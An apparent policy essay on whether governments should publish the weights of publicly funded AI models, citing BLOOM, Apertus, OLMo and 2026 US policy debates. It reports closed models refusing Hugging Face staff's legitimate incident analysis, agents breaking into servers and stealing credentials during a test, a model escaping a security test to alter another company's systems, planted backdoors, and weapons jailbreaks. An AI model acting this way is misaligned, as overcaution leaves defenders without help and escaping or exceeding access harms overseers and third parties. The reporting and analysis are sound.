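The benefits to defenders are just as uncertain. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models to investigate because closed models had misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety group, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,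 it didn’t* reports both views.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open weights help people find and repair flaws. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that open models seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips for running open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

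Epoch AI's tests with GLM-5.3 support Papadatos's point about speed. The model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. Firefox's developers could use the same model to find flaws earlier. To learn which effect is larger, researchers could record, for a sample of serious flaws, when an open model first helped someone find, repair or exploit each one and how long the repair took to reach users.

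## Whether publicly funded model weights should be open

In 2023 one critic of Britain's new task force suggested that ministers could show they took existential risk seriously by at least announcing that they would not share the weights of any model they paid for, or the details of how to build it. The task force never trained a national model, so the government did not have to decide. France, Switzerland and the United States have all put public money into models that anyone can download.

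### The two arguments

The argument for publishing runs as follows:

1. The public paid for the model.
2. People should be able to use what they paid for unless there is a good reason to stop them.
3. With the weights, outsiders can check the model and build on it.
4. Open weights make countries and cyber defenders less dependent on a few companies.
5. These benefits are greater than any extra harm from publishing.

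The argument for withholding starts from different facts:

1. Nobody can take weights back after publication.
2. A state should not pay for tools that help people cause mass harm.
3. A safety programme should not speed up the race to build more powerful AI.
4. A published model may do one or both of these things.

Someone could accept nearly all of these premises at once. The two sides mainly disagree about the last premise in each list, and whether those premises are true depends on the model. Promising to withhold or publish every model means deciding before anyone has examined the models.

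### BLOOM, Apertus and OLMo

BLOOM was an early attempt to give researchers a large language model that no company controlled. More than 1,000 volunteers built it in a project called BigScience, which the company Hugging Face coordinated. France gave them time worth about €3 million on a public supercomputer near Paris. BigScience released the model in July 2022. It has 176 billion weights, about as many as OpenAI's closed GPT-3.

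Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights. About 40% of its training text is in languages other than English, including Romansh and Swiss German.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, has published OLMo models since 2024. Private money paid for most of the early work. In August 2025 the NSF promised Ai2 $75 million to build open models for science, and Nvidia promised support worth $77 million.

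| | BLOOM | Apertus | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main support | French public computing, volunteers | Swiss public universities and computing | Ai2, later the NSF and Nvidia |
| Licence | Responsible AI License, which forbids a list of uses | Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use | Apache 2.0 |
| Released | Weights, code, part of the training data | Weights, code, scripts to rebuild the data | Weights, code, data, training logs |
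| Safety conditions | Users must pass the restrictions on | Acceptable-use policy and an optional filter for personal data | Guidelines on responsible use |

BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to give medical advice, among other things. A hospital would probably obey, but a fraudster who downloads the model anonymously has no reason to. The Apertus team tried to solve the narrower problem of personal data. People can ask the team to remove their data, and it publishes a file that users can run to filter such data out of the model's answers, which it advises them to update every six months. This is one of the few ways to correct a model after release, but it works only if users cooperate.

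All three models were weaker than the best closed models when they came out, so their marginal risk was probably small. They show that a government can pay for an open model and get useful research from it, but they are poor evidence about what a government should do with a stronger model.

### What the public gets for its money

Public funding alone does not determine whether a model's weights should be open. Under US grant rules, universities can generally keep the copyright in what they produce, while the government may use it for federal purposes. Governments also fund things they are not generally expected to share, such as warships and collections of dangerous viruses. Taxpayers have a good claim to benefit from a publicly funded model, but those without suitable hardware would benefit more from a free website where they could use the model than from the weights.

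Open weights let outsiders make checks that an interface does not allow, but weights alone leave some important questions unanswered. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites research in which as few as 250 planted documents gave a language model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. A researcher who has only the weights may never find the backdoor, but one who also has the training data can at least search for the planted documents. Ai2 has built a tool that matches passages in OLMo's answers to its training text, which outsiders cannot do with most open-weight models. The argument that outsiders should be able to check models therefore supports publishing data and code as well as weights.

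Publishing a model's weights does not mean that anyone has checked the model. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposed, and most met none.

Finding a flaw in an open-weight model also does less good than finding one in ordinary open-source software. Users install a repaired web browser because the flaw endangers them, but a flaw in a model's safeguards endangers other people, so an attacker keeps the old version. CBS News reported that Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot and had received no reply. Even an immediate repair would not have changed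 the copies already on people's computers. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models that have been modified to remove their tendency to refuse.

Independence is a stronger reason for openness, because a foreign government cannot switch off a model that runs on a country's own computers. Emmanuel Macron raised the danger of such a shutdown with American AI executives at the G7 summit in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. Free Chinese models offer some protection, but China may not keep providing them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including the option of ending public release (CNAS, 2026). If releases stopped,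 users would keep the models they already had, but those models would slowly fall behind. A public programme that released a new model every year would help these users if its models were good enough to use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights got their best example of a benefit to defenders in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in how the company processed uploads. The agents then stole passwords and other credentials and spread through several groups of internal computers over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know at the time whose agents they were, but OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that its agents had broken in during a test.

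Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. Its staff first tried leading closed models, including, according to CBS News, Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. The staff then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own computers. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days, and neither the stolen credentials nor the attack data left the company.

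Hugging Face earns money from open models, so it had an interest in telling this story. But it was also admitting to a break-in, and it drew the modest lesson that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Developers of closed models could fix part of the problem by approving defenders in advance, but the defenders would still have to send stolen passwords to another company's servers during a crisis.

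The example supports having open models, but it is much weaker evidence that a government should add another. GLM-5.2 was already free, so a Swiss or British model that was no better would have added nothing to this investigation and little to an attack. A supporter of public models cannot argue that a model is both too weak to help attackers and vital to defenders, unless it has an advantage that only defenders care about.

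A trusted origin may be such an advantage. The Manhattan Institute cites a test by Booz Allen, a US government contractor, in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. A bank or ministry that refuses to run Chinese models for this reason would gain from a weaker model whose history it could inspect, while an attacker would not care where a model came from.

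### Whether the case for withholding holds up

The first premise of the case for withholding weights, that release cannot be undone, is true of the file but less true of easy access to a large model. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a government could make a dangerous model hard to get by acting against the websites that distribute it and the cloud companies that run it. Critics reply that copies spread around the world within minutes and that only honest users would obey. Each claim is plausible for some models. Someone who needs eight expensive chips to run a model will probably have to rent them from a company that the government can act against, but no government could recall a biology model that fits on a laptop once it has been released.

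Withheld weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its first LLaMA model, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights online. A promise not to publish weights does little to contain them if a university keeps them on a badly protected server.

Irreversibility is also a reason to test a model before publishing it, not to withhold it forever.

Hardly anyone would reject the second premise, that a state should not pay for tools of mass harm. It is especially compelling in biology, where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that a capable model could soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. But the premise applies to funding as much as publication, so the state should not build a model that is useful only for mass harm, even if it keeps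 the model secret. Withholding the weights makes sense for a model that is useful to vaccine researchers but dangerous in other hands.

Evidence that a particular model would help someone cause mass harm is hard to get. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and that it answered. This shows that the model did not refuse, but not that the answer was correct or that a beginner could have followed it.

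The third premise, about the race, applies differently to releasing a model's weights and releasing its training recipe. A leading company learns little from the weights of a model a year behind its own. It may gain more from the recipe, which could make its training cheaper. So the 2023 critic was right to ask that the building details stay private as well as the weights. However, free models can reduce the leaders' profits. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both face price pressure from cheaper Chinese models. That pressure could leave them with less to invest or make them race harder to stay ahead, and there is no good evidence on which effect is larger.

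The 2023 demand was too broad to apply to all publicly funded models. It would have stopped AISI's researchers and their partners from publishing the models they trained without dangerous biological knowledge, and publishing those models was itself safety research. The demand made much more sense for a British frontier model.

### The positions of 2026 and the interests behind them

The debate in Washington over Chinese models in the summer of 2026 prompted many statements on open weights, often from people who stood to gain or lose money. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the text of the industry letter of 24 July. PPC Land counted 77 signatories when Anthropic replied on 27 July, and a later version lists about 270. They include Nvidia and AMD, which sell chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out the computers that run open models. According to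 The Decoder, many signatories also want to weaken the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI signed late, although the New York Times had reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

The signatories admit that modified models are hard to trace and that developers lose control of published weights. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The first two would be sensible uses of a safety budget whether or not developers published their model weights.

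Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good. He wanted three narrower measures: keeping advanced chips from China, stopping the large-scale copying of American models by training other models on their answers, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The third is more convincing because Anthropic would also bear its costs, though a large company can afford tests more easily than a small one. Amodei spoke well of proposals to exempt weaker models built by start-ups and universities, which would cover most publicly funded models.

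CNAS publishes its authors' own views. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and the Energy Department to run secret tests. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that also funds AI safety research, supported the report. In August, CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) opposed both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and called for direct action against the models' developers. Remler also thinks officials should measure what a model can do in absolute terms, not how far it trails American ones. That is a useful corrective to judging models by their marginal risk. If ten models could each help start an epidemic, an eleventh adds little risk, but a government still has good reason not to pay for it.

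The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers government restrictions a greater danger at present than the models themselves, and worries that officials will favour one way of building AI over another. Its essay cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence but wrongly attributes it to Claude. The error does not affect the argument about openness, but it might make readers wonder how closely the author looked at the case.

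The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours market competition, proposes giving AI companies the exemption from competition law that they want, so that they can cooperate on security and on preventing the copying of their models. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. The institute wants to reverse China's lead. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American models 36.5%. The institute acknowledges that the models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' trade secrets. Few models may meet all three conditions. But a predictable schedule would suit a public programme, which has no trade secrets or profits to protect.

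### American policy since 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, studied open weights in 2024 and advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict publication yet. Its plan started with collecting evidence, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May, before companies had to comply. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than the NTIA by describing open models as strategically valuable, according to State of AI.

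The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary tests for models with strong cyber abilities. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* points out that the order bars the use of its provisions to justify mandatory licences. Ten days later the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. It could do so because those models were closed and ran on computers Anthropic controlled.

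*China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, in The Straits Times, reported from unnamed sources that officials told AI companies on 4 August that the testing scheme would not cover open-weight models. MacCarthy illustrates the problem with Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would therefore be exempt from the federal tests. Publishing a model's weights makes its risks harder to correct, so it is a strange reason to exempt the model from testing.

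Restrictions on Chinese open models were still under discussion. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not put the models' developers on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, for copying American models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) found that month that outsiders did not know exactly which models the unpublished testing framework covered.

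Congress has shown more interest in promoting American open models than in restricting them. A bill by Representative Gabe Evans would have the Commerce Department help companies adopt them and publish comparisons with models from hostile countries. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, according to his office. The FRONTIER Act would impose duties on developers of the most capable models, including reviews by independent organisations. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the Act's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. Both bills face the same January deadline as the CAISI bills.

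As of December 2026, no announced federal rule stops an American university from publishing the weights of a model built with a government grant. The NSF is funding some of these models.

### Options between publishing and withholding

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on demonstrated safety and the risks of its intended setting. A funder could publish weak models at once, require tests for any model close to the best open ones, and offer only managed access to anything more dangerous. Safety is hard to demonstrate because tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but cannot rule out that someone will later find a way to make it so. The funder has to say in advance which tests are enough, or a cautious official could always ask for another.

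Delaying the release of model weights gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. Suppose a publicly funded model finds software flaws better than any open model does. The team could give browser makers and hospitals' software suppliers access for four months so they can repair the flaws it finds, and then publish the weights. A fixed delay lets users plan, but the funder needs the power to extend it if testing reveals new risks. The team could instead wait until someone else publishes an equally capable model, which keeps the marginal risk low but loses most of the benefit of being first.

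Managed access suits a model that a limited number of people need. The LLaMA leak suggests that those people should work on computers the funder controls, because downloaded copies can leak. Someone has to pay for the computers, check applicants and answer complaints. Slow checks may put small teams and foreign researchers at a disadvantage. A funder could reduce this problem with a standard form, a decision within two weeks and an appeal to someone outside the project.

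The remaining option is to write security duties into grants, which would apply before anyone decides whether to release the weights. A grant can require a team to encrypt the weights, limit who may copy them, keep a record of access and report a theft within a day. In 2024, RAND described five levels of security for weights, from stopping amateurs to resisting the most capable states. An ordinary university laboratory would struggle to get beyond the lower levels. If the funder expects more, the grant has to pay for it. The duties must also continue after the funding ends, because the weights will still exist.

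### What a grant can require and what needs a law

A grant condition binds only the people who accept the money. If a university publishes weights it agreed to withhold, the funder can stop payments, ask for its money back and refuse future applications. It cannot order other people to delete their copies or restrict a company that builds the same model with private funds. Within these limits, the funder can require tests or forbid publication without asking a legislature, and an applicant who dislikes the terms can seek funding elsewhere.

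The US Constitution sets some limits on the conditions attached to public funding. The Supreme Court has allowed the government to decide what speech a public programme pays for, but in 2013 it held that the government could not require American groups to adopt its policy on prostitution to receive money to fight AIDS. By analogy, a condition on the weights of the funded model is fairly safe, while a demand that a funded university never publish any model would be much easier to challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system protect speech regardless. For example, the law could give officials a short deadline, make them prove the danger and let the developer go quickly to court.

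Export controls and licensing laws apply even to people who never took public money, which makes them more powerful than grant conditions and harder to justify. US export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can freely download, so a government that wants to stop a release has to act before publication. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still reduce the risk afterwards, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one, since large models need them. Chinese companies have used remote access to get around the chip controls, and in November the Commerce Department issued a rule on such access.

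Britain has no First Amendment, but the Human Rights Act protects freedom of expression, so a restriction on publication needs a basis in law and has to be proportionate. The European Union imposes extra safety duties on general-purpose models that exceed a computing threshold, and publishing the weights does not remove those duties. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations. A standard estimate of the computing used in training is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For the larger Apertus model this gives:

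6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Apertus is therefore below the threshold, though a public model only twice as demanding to train would be above it.

### A decision procedure

A funder could put the following questions into every grant that might produce a model:

1. **What do people need the weights for?** If an interface, a paper or the code would give them nearly all of the benefit, release that instead.
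2. **What could an attacker do with the model?** Test it with its safeguards removed, with further training and with useful software attached. Compare the result with the best models already available.
3. **Would it give new help with mass harm?** If it would, or if nobody can tell, keep the weights on controlled computers and offer managed access.
4. **Would the weights or the recipe help the leading companies build more powerful AI?** If so, withhold the part that would.
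5. **If none of these is a reason to withhold, publish.** Include the data and code where the law allows.

A panel that includes experts in cyber and biological attacks could decide whether to release a model's weights. The decision should not be made by the researcher or minister involved, because both have a stake in the release. The panel could have a deadline of perhaps 60 days, give its reasons in writing and set a date for reviewing any refusal.

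In a close case, the panel can compare publication with managed access. Publishing is better if:

benefit that managed access would lose > added chance of a disaster × cost of the disaster

The first case, a testing tool, is usually easy to decide. Inspect, AISI's testing software, contains no model weights, and other testers need the code. AISI was right to publish it and to keep its most dangerous test questions private. But if a tool includes a model trained to defeat chatbots' safeguards, the chatbots' developers should get it a few weeks before others do, so that they can repair those safeguards.

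The panel should also approve small research models quickly. Suppose a university team trains a model with a billion weights to lie, so that other researchers can test lie detectors on it. They need the weights to run the detectors, and fraudsters can already download free models that lie far more fluently. The panel should publish the model after a short check, since a full set of tests could cost more than the model did. The check should still cover the training data, because even a small model can be dangerous if someone trained it on detailed laboratory instructions.

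Hospitals and companies benefit from running a national language model on their own computers, and would lose much of that benefit if they had to use it through a government website. Suppose the model is worth £50 million to its users and managed access would lose £40 million of that. If the worst realistic misuse is £100 million of extra fraud, publication is better unless it raises the chance of that misuse by more than 40 percentage points. Publishing a model that trails the best open ones by a year would almost certainly raise it by less. If the model were better than all of them at cyberattacks, the panel should delay release and let defenders use it first. The weights might be fit to publish even if the training data are not, for example because a broadcaster lent its archive for training only.

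The same calculation gives a very different answer for a biology model that could help design a dangerous virus. Suppose this model is also worth £50 million, and managed access for approved laboratories would lose only £10 million of that. An epidemic that killed ten million people would cost £20 trillion if each prevented death is worth £2 million. Publishing is better only if it adds less than this to the chance of such an epidemic:

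£10 million ÷ £20 trillion = 1 in 2 million

No test of a biology model can rule out a risk that small, so the panel should choose managed access. It should also withhold the training recipe if a small team could afford to repeat the training. The panel should base these decisions on what a model can do rather than on its subject, so it should publish a model that predicts how wheat proteins fold if the tests find nothing worrying.

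### A frontier model built by a state

The 2023 demand is right in the extreme case it was made for, where a government builds one of the most capable models in the world. A safety programme that published such a model would be doing what its critics feared. No open model would be as good, so attackers would gain every ability that the models they already have lack. Rivals could copy the weights and the training method, and other governments might hurry to catch up.

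Withholding the weights is also dangerous, because the government alone would then control an extremely powerful tool. It could use the model to watch its citizens or to find flaws in other countries' systems, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. The July letter makes a similar complaint about leaving advanced AI to a few companies, and that complaint applies at least as strongly to one state. Managed access should therefore include testers and judges who do not answer to the ministers in charge, and the law should specify what the government may use the model for.

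To keep the weights closed, the government would also have to protect them from the most capable foreign spies, which is far more than most universities or start-ups can do. If it can't, it may be paying to build a model for whichever country steals it, and deciding not to publish the weights would make little difference. Before training begins, a panel should determine whether the government can protect them.
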